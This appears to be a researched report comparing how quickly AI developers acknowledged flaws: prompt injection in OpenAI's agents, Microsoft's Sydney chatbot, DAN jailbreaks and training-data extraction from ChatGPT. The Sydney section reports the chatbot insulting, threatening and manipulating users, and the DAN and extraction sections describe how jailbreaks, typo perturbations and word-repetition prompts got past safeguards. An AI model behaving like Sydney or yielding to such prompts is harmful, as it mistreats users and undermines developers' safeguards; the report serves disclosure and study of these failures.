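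OpenAI said it had trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It disclosed this class of attacks before it had seen outsiders use them, so the acknowledgment lag for those exploits may be negative. The company still expected attackers to find other exploits, so the update was only a mitigation.

In 2023, OpenAI compared one form of prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. By late 2025, its forecast had changed, and it was comparing prompt injection to scams, which people can reduce but don't expect to eliminate.

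In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* applied the same idea to product design. It described an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025, an email that resembled an ordinary message about company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI said that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie.

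OpenAI's answer was to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A company that lets customer service workers issue refunds also limits the refund amount, because some customers will lie. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside site, a separate check can block the transfer or ask the user first. This check protects some data but does not stop attackers from fooling the model.

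OpenAI also puts an "Elevated risk" label on some features. According to OpenAI's help page, the label marks risks that the industry's defenses do not yet fully address, such as prompt injection in Codex, the company's coding assistant, when it has network access. In late November 2026, more than four years after the preprint, the flaw was publicly acknowledged and had many mitigations, but no fix. OpenAI still called prompt injection "an evolving security challenge" and warned that its safety tips might not prevent every attack.

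## Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, 2022–2023

Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chatbot it was building into its search engine, Bing. In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had turned hostile. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version to a much wider audience, and it insulted and threatened some of those users too. Ordinary users could set off this persona breakdown by arguing with the chatbot or talking to it for long enough.

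Microsoft publicly acknowledged the problem 84 days after the forum complaint and 8 days after the launch. The better measure of the delay depends partly on whether both versions ran on OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft has given conflicting answers about that.

### A complaint on the support forum

Deepa Gupta posted the complaint on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gupta said the chatbot "became rude" after being compared to a robot named Sofia (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". It also rejected Gupta's feedback and called itself "perfect and superior" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

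Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) points out. That doesn't excuse the replies, because people often get angry with software and a chatbot for the general public has to cope with that.

The support agent who answered the post did not recognize the product and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The confusion is understandable, because Microsoft was testing the chatbot in only a few countries and Gupta had misspelled its code name as "Sidney". Another user wrote in the thread that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found a further complaint in the thread from December 5.

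Gupta's post was both the first public report and the notice to the developer, so there was no disclosure window. It is debatable whether Microsoft confirmed receipt, because the agent replied but could not have passed the complaint to the right team without knowing which product it concerned.

An older report may exist, because one of Marcus's readers found a 2021 post on the same forum that mentions a Bing chatbot named Sydney. That date fits Microsoft's later statement that it began testing in India in late 2020. The reader did not say that the post described any hostility, so November 23 remains the earliest known date.

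### The launch and the viral conversations

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and began admitting people from a waiting list. The next day Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype. He said Microsoft had tried it in India and other smaller markets and had not had time to erase the name from the system before the launch. The interview, which another of Marcus's readers later quoted, undercuts Matsakis's complaint that Microsoft did not initially reveal the Indian test. But the quoted passage does not mention any problems during the test.

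*Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the articles that followed. On February 10, Ars Technica reported that people had used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its secrets. On February 14, the site described how the chatbot reacted badly to one of its articles.

Users were also sharing screenshots of conversations, including one in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and argued with a user who disagreed. Silicon Republic noted that such screenshots were hard to verify, but several news sites had received similar responses. Picciano's *Microsoft looks to tame the nasty side of its Bing* quotes an Associated Press article, which reported that Bing might insult a user's looks or compare the user to Hitler.

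The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, on February 16. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and claimed that he was not happily married.

### Microsoft's diagnosis

Microsoft had acknowledged the problem on February 15, one day before Roose's column, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The post began with good news, including that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. Further down, Microsoft wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give responses that were unhelpful or not "in line with our designed tone".

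The post was mild, given that the chatbot had threatened people. It still counts as an acknowledgment because Microsoft publicly confirmed that the behavior occurred and that the company had not intended it.

Microsoft offered two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both explanations fit how the product worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), a document on the product's safety measures, Bing sent the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and some search results for each reply. As a conversation grew, it could make up more of that input. If an angry message led to an angry reply, that reply became part of the input for the next one, which made another angry reply more likely. Gupta's argument with the chatbot seems to have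 followed this pattern.

Microsoft said most users would not encounter the problem, because triggering it took a lot of prompting. On February 17 it told Prakash that 90% of conversations had been shorter than 15 messages (*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, 2023). That means about one in ten had reached 15 messages. If Microsoft was also counting Bing's replies, fewer than one in ten had reached 15 questions. Most of the long conversations may also have been free of the problem.

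Length and tone may not be the whole explanation. A commenter in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected that Microsoft had skipped an important stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way, and ChatGPT was much more polite. The commenter thought Microsoft had instead trained Sydney to imitate sample conversations, and later wrote that this had proved correct. The commenter also noted that the chatbot could turn hostile after finding something in a web search. Poor training could have made the persona unstable, in which case long conversations merely gave it more chances to fail.

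### What the turn limit repaired

On February 17, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply. Bing also began declining questions about its feelings or Sydney, saying it preferred not to continue the conversation. These changes came 10 days after the launch and 86 days after Gupta's complaint.

The limit was a sensible emergency measure. It stopped conversations at a third of the length at which Microsoft had noticed problems, and each new session started without the previous conversation. Microsoft could introduce it quickly because it did not require retraining the model.

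The five-turn limit was only a mitigation. The same model could still produce a hostile reply within those five turns, and some users soon found ways to bring Sydney back. The limit also cut off people who had good reasons for a long conversation, and many users complained that the chatbot had become useless.

Within days Microsoft announced it was raising the limit. Windows Central reports that the company was also using people's ratings to improve the chatbot. Longer conversations may have become safer if the ratings made the model more stable, but Microsoft could also have raised the limit because it had decided to accept more risk. In its April document, Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other ways to mitigate it.

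About a year and a half after the launch, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that people had encountered similar personas in Microsoft Copilot (the renamed chatbot) and in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The commenter suggested that these models might have learned the persona from Sydney conversations posted online. If so, publishing examples of this kind of flaw carries an unusual risk, because later models can be trained on them. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and nobody could have warned users about Sydney without describing what it did.

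### "Literally zero negative feedback"

On February 19, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, called the chatbot's behavior "a genuine surprise" on Twitter. He wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year and that Microsoft had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

The next day, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping firm Nomic, used the social network Mastodon to share a link to Gupta's complaint. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* (2023) instead credits the blogger René Walter with drawing attention to it. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, at first took it for a hoax. According to Matsakis, Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

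Ribas published a post on February 21 that repeated Microsoft's explanation that long chats caused the problem and promised more work to prevent "offensive and harmful content". When Mollman asked about Gupta's conversation, Microsoft pointed to Ribas's post and did not comment on the conversation.

| Date | Event | Days after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2022 | Gupta posts the complaint | 0 |
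| December 5 | Another complaint appears in the thread | 12 |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | 76 |
| February 15 | Microsoft acknowledges the problem | 84 |
| February 17 | Microsoft limits conversations to five turns | 86 |
| February 19 | Parakhin says there was no such feedback | 88 |
| February 20 | Schmidt draws attention to the complaint | 89 |
| February 21 | Ribas repeats the diagnosis | 90 |

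Microsoft acknowledged the problem 84 days after the complaint and 8 days (84 − 76) after the launch. The lag for the new version was at most 8 days, since that count starts at the launch rather than at the first report of a flaw. The first report of hostility after the launch came no later than February 14, the day before Microsoft's post.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem five days before Schmidt's post, evidently in response to the viral conversations. There is no sign that Gupta's complaint contributed.

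### Whether Microsoft knew

Windows Central concluded that Microsoft either didn't know how its chatbot behaved or was negligent in releasing it. Gupta's post supports the charge of negligence, because it had been on Microsoft's own website for 76 days when the new Bing launched.

Gupta's transcript is probably real, although nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed that it is. The product was in a limited test, so reporters could not try it afterwards. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* (2023) found from the thread's history that nobody had revised the posts since their original dates, so a forger would have had to imitate the new Bing's style months before its launch. Microsoft also confirmed that it had tested Sydney in India. The forum had disappeared by July 2025, and only an archived copy remains.

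A real complaint on a company's website doesn't show that the people in charge read it. The support agent's reply suggests the complaint went no further. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for overlooking chatbots' well-known tendency to misbehave when users provoke them.

A Microsoft spokesperson also said that the Indian tests used "earlier models", which would make Gupta's complaint weaker evidence about the system the company launched in February. Parakhin described a series of gradual changes that began with a model called Turing-Megatron and ended with the best model OpenAI had produced. If Gupta had been talking to an older model, the 84-day figure would cover two different systems that happened to fail in a similar way.

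This defense has weakened over time. In a June 2024 New York Times story, republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, before its public release. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

The New Yorker made the same claim in April 2026, and this time Microsoft confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The confirmation doesn't show which model Gupta used, since Microsoft may have been running more than one. But Microsoft had been examining GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and its spokesperson's denial is no longer a reason to think Gupta used an older model. The 84-day figure is therefore easier to defend than it was in 2023.

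Kokotajlo also made a more serious allegation about Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, which was supposed to review new models before release. He had heard that the board learned of the Indian tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. If that is right, people at one or both companies knew about the behavior before February 7. However, the account was secondhand, and Shaw disputed it.

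The New Yorker's investigation partly supports this account. It reports that Microsoft released the model in India without completing a required safety review, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". This does not show that Microsoft ignored complaints about hostility, and the skipped review could even explain why nobody was looking for them.

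OpenAI also gave Microsoft a more general warning early in 2023 that releasing the chatbot without more training risked inaccurate or bizarre responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

There is therefore good evidence that Microsoft knew its chatbot might behave strangely. The evidence that its leaders knew about the hostile replies in India is weaker, because it depends mainly on Kokotajlo's secondhand account. Parakhin's claim of "literally zero negative feedback" was wrong, but he may have believed it.

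### The precedent of Tay

Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, launched on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and admitted at the time that some of its responses were "inappropriate". In February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the episode had pushed the company to solve such problems before they could recur.

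Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, some of whom deliberately taught it abuse, but Sydney could become hostile to a single user who was not trying to do that. A team that had studied Tay might have prepared for trolls and slurs but not for a chatbot that argued about the date. Parakhin said that before the launch the team had focused on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI).

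Microsoft also had more to lose by withdrawing the new Bing than it had with Tay, which was an experiment. Bing was competing with Google, and people were already waiting to use the chatbot. Limiting conversation length let Microsoft keep the product running.

### Whether a laboratory could have found it

After Roose's conversation with Sydney, Scott said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who headed Microsoft's consumer marketing, told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the interview.

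Before the launch, Microsoft ran many rounds of tests in which experts tried to provoke harmful responses. But employees checking a list of harms may not spend two hours discussing a chatbot's feelings, as Roose did. Microsoft said it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for "social entertainment".

"Impossible" is too strong, though. By April 2023, Microsoft had a system that tested conversations automatically. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, an AI model played the user, and GPT-4 checked the transcripts for harmful content. Such a system could presumably have simulated a rude user for 30 turns if someone had thought to try it. In 2026, Lu and colleagues used simulated users to study how personas drift in other models.

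Microsoft could also test the chatbot outside the laboratory without launching it worldwide, and it had already done so with a smaller group of real users in India. At least one of them apparently found the problem and reported it in November.

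## The DAN jailbreak prompts, from December 2022

In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Reddit users began sharing prompts that asked it to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Unlike most of the people Sydney insulted, these users were trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

OpenAI had already warned that ChatGPT would sometimes give harmful answers. By March 2023 it had confirmed that jailbreaks existed, but it declined to comment on DAN. It also changed its models without saying which jailbreaks it had blocked, so users often noticed that a prompt had stopped working but could not tell when or why.

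### From Reddit to the newspapers

Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to DAN to December 15, 2022, and credits a Reddit user called Seabout. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a college student named Walker, who posted as walkerspider that month. Slashdot quotes one of walkerspider's conversations, in which DAN gives the date as December 14. This is weak evidence because the prompt encouraged ChatGPT to make up things it could not know, but it fits the other accounts. The sources disagree about who wrote the first posts, but they probably date from December 14 or 15.

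Users were jailbreaking ChatGPT before DAN appeared. According to Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, they had been doing so since its release, at first simply by asking it to ignore its rules. Walker told Getahun that the DAN prompt took about an hour and a half to put together. He had wanted a neutral character, unlike the "evil" ones other users were making, and thought OpenAI's restrictions also blocked harmless content.

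Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They reworded it and numbered the new versions. In early February 2023, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added an imaginary penalty for refusing. By February 7, DAN had reached version 6.0, according to Kotaku. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reports that version 5.0 could make ChatGPT endorse violence and discrimination.

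CNBC covered DAN on February 6 in *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules*, and someone posted a summary of the article on OpenAI's forum. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI had not heard of DAN.

### What OpenAI acknowledged

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. It described this as a mistake by the model and did not say that people could deliberately get around the rules with text that anyone could copy. If the warning still counts as acknowledging jailbreaks, OpenAI acknowledged them about 15 days before DAN appeared, so the lag is negative.

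On February 16, 2023, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, a post mostly about bias and how far users should be able to customize ChatGPT. The post conceded that ChatGPT sometimes failed to refuse when it should. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published on March 14, said more directly that jailbreaks still existed. Within days, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on Twitter that the company released its models partly so that the public would look for weaknesses.

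| Date | Event | Days after the first DAN guide |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with a general warning | −15 |
| December 15 | First known guide to DAN | 0 |
| February 6, 2023 | CNBC covers DAN | 53 |
| February 7 | DAN reaches version 6.0 | 54 |
| February 16 | OpenAI says ChatGPT sometimes fails to refuse | 63 |
| March 14 | OpenAI's GPT-4 report says jailbreaks still exist | 89 |

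The March report is the earliest known statement in which OpenAI plainly acknowledged jailbreaks, though its staff may have done so earlier on social media. People were jailbreaking ChatGPT from its first day, so OpenAI took at most 104 days to acknowledge jailbreaks in general.

There is no acknowledgment date for DAN itself. OpenAI declined to comment when Vice and The Washington Post asked about it, and did not immediately respond to Getahun. The acknowledgment lag was therefore at least two months by mid-February, and the general statement in March did not end it.

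People use jailbreaks deliberately, so they do not need a warning as they might about an instruction hidden in an email. Those who needed a warning were mainly businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models and might have relied on the content rules to protect them. These businesses could learn from a general admission that they should not rely on the rules. Before deciding what to do that week, they would also have wanted to know whether the prompt in the news still worked, which a general admission did not cover.

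### Time online and time effective

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The paper counts 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labeled them that way.

The researchers looked for prompts that descended from one another by measuring the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups.

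About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and had two accounts sharing their prompts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and had 24 accounts. Successful prompts probably attract more people to copy and modify them, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

The group of prompts containing DAN and its close variants lasted 276 days, from January 8 to October 11, 2023, starting 24 days after the first known guide. The researchers probably missed the original posts, because they took only posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks or something similar from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, and their prompts from that forum begin in February. Using this dataset's start date for DAN would make OpenAI's lag look more than three weeks shorter.

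These spans measure how long people kept posting similar prompts, not how long the prompts worked. A prompt can stay on a website for months after a developer has blocked it, and people may stop sharing one that still works because they prefer a newer one.

In the study, five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. The success rates come from tests on the March 2023 versions of the two models, which OpenAI still offered to programmers. Nobody had tested the earliest prompt on the then-current version of ChatGPT throughout those 240 days, so the results don't show that OpenAI left a working jailbreak alone for eight months.

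Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 largest groups on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered a forbidden question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

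The rate without a jailbreak was high because the test included topics such as political lobbying and legal advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but its model often discussed anyway. The prompts made a bigger difference on questions about illegal activity, where they raised the March version's success rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

Most of the prompts had stopped working by the November version, but they were still online. They would have the same long spans in the dataset whether they had failed in July or November.

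### How prompts replaced one another

Jailbreak Chat, a website that Alex Albert created in early 2023, collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors voted them up or down depending on how well they worked, according to Fortune (2023). *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate which prompts people used each day between late February and late December 2023.

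The researchers could not see what people had typed into ChatGPT, so they modeled it. They assumed that half of jailbreakers were novices, who tended to pick the prompts with the most votes, and that half were experienced users, who tended to pick those gaining votes fastest. In the resulting series, one prompt after another became popular, then declined as the next one rose.

This picture of 2023 is plausible, but it depends on the votes. Shen and colleagues found that the site stopped updating after May. If so, much of the later change may have come from people voting on old prompts, and the model could have missed new prompts that spread elsewhere.

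Piet and colleagues combined these estimates with about 900 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. They checked the prompts from that collection by hand and kept about a third, because many of the rest were role-plays that worked for a single purpose. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Nine months later, the share of jailbreaks it missed had risen from 0.2% to 5.5%.

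A second detector retrained itself every week, using its own classifications as labels for the new examples. With both detectors set to flag one harmless request in 1,000, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the unchanged one caught 95.8%.

Developers who update their defenses at intervals are therefore most exposed just before each update. But in the last month of data, a detector retrained monthly did as well as the one retrained weekly, because popular prompts changed gradually.

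Retraining a chatbot's main model takes much longer. Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more, which is a good reason to put a separate detector in front of the model.

Frequent updates also do little against an attack that looks completely new. The researchers tested their self-training detector on automatically generated strings like those Zou and colleagues described in 2023, and it caught only 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A slower method, which checked whether a suspicious piece of text also got the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 79%.

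### Silent mitigation

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Washington Post in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. The newspaper found that OpenAI tended not to discuss how it dealt with particular loopholes. Walker and others guessed from ChatGPT's refusals that the company was blocking DAN.

OpenAI did not explain its silence, but there are several likely reasons. Announcing that it had blocked a certain prompt would have shown jailbreakers what to reword and drawn attention to the versions that still worked. When a company retrains a model on many examples at once, it may not know which prompts the new version will resist until people try them. Jailbreaks also fell outside OpenAI's first bug bounty program, so the company had no open report to close for most jailbreakers.

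Some jailbreakers were secretive for the same reason. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post prompts on public sites, where developers might see them. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Whether a post on an invitation-only server counts as a public report is debatable, and counting it could start that group's lag almost five months earlier.

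The evidence for OpenAI's largest known change of 2023 is indirect. Between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the main jailbreak prompts fell from 67.1% to 10.3%, but the model answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before. When Shen and colleagues put a harmless arithmetic question inside one of the blocked prompts, the November version refused to answer that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that recognized the jailbreak prompts themselves.

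It was only a mitigation. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

The researchers could narrow down the date of the change only because OpenAI had kept old versions available to programmers. The two versions are 146 days apart, so OpenAI mitigated the main jailbreak prompts somewhere between 180 and 326 days after the first DAN guide. However, Reddit users had said the original prompt was failing within days. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI made a series of small changes and people kept finding ways around them, in which case the mitigation has no single date.

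Ordinary ChatGPT users knew even less, because they could not try the same prompt on an earlier version. A business could not have found out in March whether its chatbot had been vulnerable in January. A single refusal also did not show that OpenAI had blocked DAN.

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which developed the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

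### A withheld jailbreak in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, soon claimed to have broken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic argued that nobody had shown the model's strongest safeguards letting through anything truly dangerous. By 2026, a developer could therefore admit that a prompt had got past a refusal and still deny that it was a jailbreak.

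A separate report had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of this and, on June 12, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. An official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to the reported problems.

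Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days after the order, confirmed the bypass and gave an account of it with dates. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things, but it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also disclosed that the classifier would block more coding requests that were harmless. OpenAI gave its users no such account in 2023 of what had changed or how the changes affected them.

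In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, and decided not to publish it. After June, anyone who published a serious jailbreak had to consider that a government might cut off users' access to the model, whereas the people who posted DAN in 2022 had risked little more than having to write another version.

Withholding the jailbreak kept it from people who might have misused it, but it also prevented outsiders from testing the claim. An acknowledgment lag is hard to measure in such a case because the public knew only that Pliny claimed to have found something, and a developer cannot confirm a flaw it has not seen. Unless Pliny also reported it privately, the developer's silence would not show how quickly it responds.

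Developers have become more willing to discuss jailbreaks in general. Anthropic wrote in June that it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to them, though it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time. It proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. DAN would have scored high on ease of use and ease of finding, and probably low on how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Pliny's jailbreak would be hard to find as long as it stayed private, but nobody else can rate it on the other three criteria.

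Anthropic later published a draft of this rating system and asked for comments. It also invited researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Some developers now pay bounties for universal jailbreaks. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change to another set of safeguards that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model, so users could date the change to the day.

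OpenAI now uses an AI model called GPT-Red to find attacks automatically, and developers train new models to resist the attacks these systems find. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui objects that this amounts to giving models a list of things not to do, and no list is complete. The history of DAN supports this objection, since users reworded the prompt after each apparent block.

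A developer can also be wrong when it says it has dealt with a jailbreak. CERT/CC published a notice about Inception, a jailbreak that used nested fictional scenarios and affected eight companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who had reported it to Anthropic says the company marked it "resolved". The researcher tried the same prompts again in late 2026 and says that they still worked on Claude and that Anthropic did not reply to emails about it. This is one person's account, retold on a Greek news site. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts for a time before they worked again on a newer model, but outsiders can't check this without a public record of what the company changed and when.

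## Training data extracted from ChatGPT, 2023

In 2023, researchers found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word indefinitely, it would eventually stop and print other text, some of it memorized in training, including strangers' phone numbers and email addresses. They warned OpenAI and, 90 days later, on November 28, described the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023).

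Users had posted examples of the same odd behavior at least six months before the paper appeared, but they had not shown where the text came from. OpenAI blocked the attack on some services and apparently never commented on it publicly. The closest it came to an acknowledgment was in a response to a lawsuit, 41 days after the paper.

### From a strange reply to a published paper

Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed the behavior on July 11 while working on attacks for an unrelated paper. The group did not understand it until 20 days later, on July 31. A first analysis then showed that long stretches of ChatGPT's output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models.

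The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30, another 30 days later. They could have sent a short warning in July, but OpenAI might have mistaken it for an ordinary complaint about nonsensical output. After sending the draft, they waited 90 days to publish, following the policy of Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. By then, they had known about the odd behavior for 140 days.

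### How the researchers recognized memorized text

A chatbot can generate a convincing fake email signature, so a signature in its output does not show that the model memorized it. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not search it for the text. Some of them had faced the same problem in an earlier study of OpenAI's GPT-2, in which the team confirmed about 600 memorized passages by searching Google by hand.

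This time the group built a substitute for OpenAI's training data. They combined four public collections, mostly of web text, into a set of more than 9 terabytes, because they expected OpenAI to have trained on many of the same pages. They made a suffix array, which is an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A computer can find a passage in this index as a person finds a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole collection. The work still took three weeks on one large machine.

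A passage counted as memorized if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched exactly. To choose that number, the researchers looked for overlaps involving news articles written after the largest collections were complete. Apart from quotations, they found no match longer than 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at twice that length. They also excluded repetitive text, such as lists of numbers.

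A match does not prove that OpenAI trained on that particular copy of a passage, but the longest passage ran to more than 4,000 characters, and a match of that length is unlikely to be a coincidence. The method is more likely to miss memorized text than to identify it wrongly, because OpenAI also trained on pages outside the four collections. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the collections contained only 70.

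### What the attack recovered

The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. They spent about $200 in fees and recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages, including news articles, poems, computer code and a Bitcoin address. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9% contained memorized ones.

The Tom's Guide headline *ChatGPT just revealed a bunch of personal user data* is misleading. The researchers matched the personal details to text from the public web, so the details were not evidence of a leak from other users' conversations. That makes the disclosure less serious, though people whose phone numbers are on an obscure page may not want a chatbot to give those numbers to strangers.

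In 50 million tokens of ordinary output, 0.02% belonged to memorized passages. The attack raised the rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%. In the strongest setting, more than 5% of the output was copied from training data. The attack produced memorized text 164 times as often with the word "company" as with "know".

The total amount ChatGPT had memorized is much less certain. The researchers recovered several megabytes of text. To estimate the total, they used the Good-Turing method, which infers how much remains unseen from how often the known items recur, and got a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token passages. They distrusted this figure because the method seriously underestimates the total when the sample is small, and thought the true amount was probably closer to a gigabyte of text. That estimate assumes that ChatGPT's memorization follows the same curve as that of GPT-Neo, a much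 smaller open model.

### Why tests and users missed it

A language model first learns to continue text from the web and other sources. At this stage it is called a base model. Developers then train it to answer questions like an assistant and to refuse some requests, a process known as alignment.

In a common test for memorization, researchers give a model a fragment of web text and check whether its continuation matches a real page. This works on base models, but an aligned chatbot tends to reply to the fragment instead of continuing it. On this test, ChatGPT appeared to have memorized almost nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model with less chatbot training, had a memorization rate of about 0.85%, more than 40 times as high.

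Nasr and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages it had already output, leaving off the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the Instruct model completed 75%. ChatGPT had therefore memorized passages that it almost never reproduced when given the preceding text.

The researchers concluded that developers should test base models as well as finished chatbots. They acknowledged that a bad result from a base model does not show that the product is unsafe, because a base model trained on the internet can produce objectionable text and the purpose of alignment is to prevent that. Outsiders could test only the finished chatbot in ChatGPT's case, because OpenAI had not released the base model.

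It is not clear why repetition undid the alignment. During training, developers join documents with a marker between them, and the model learns to disregard the text before the marker. The researchers suspect that a long run of the same token has a similar effect, so that ChatGPT continues as if starting a new document. They found signs of this inside Meta's LLaMA 7B, but LLaMA did not print training data when it stopped repeating, so this can only be part of the explanation. They also speculate that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which would have increased memorization.

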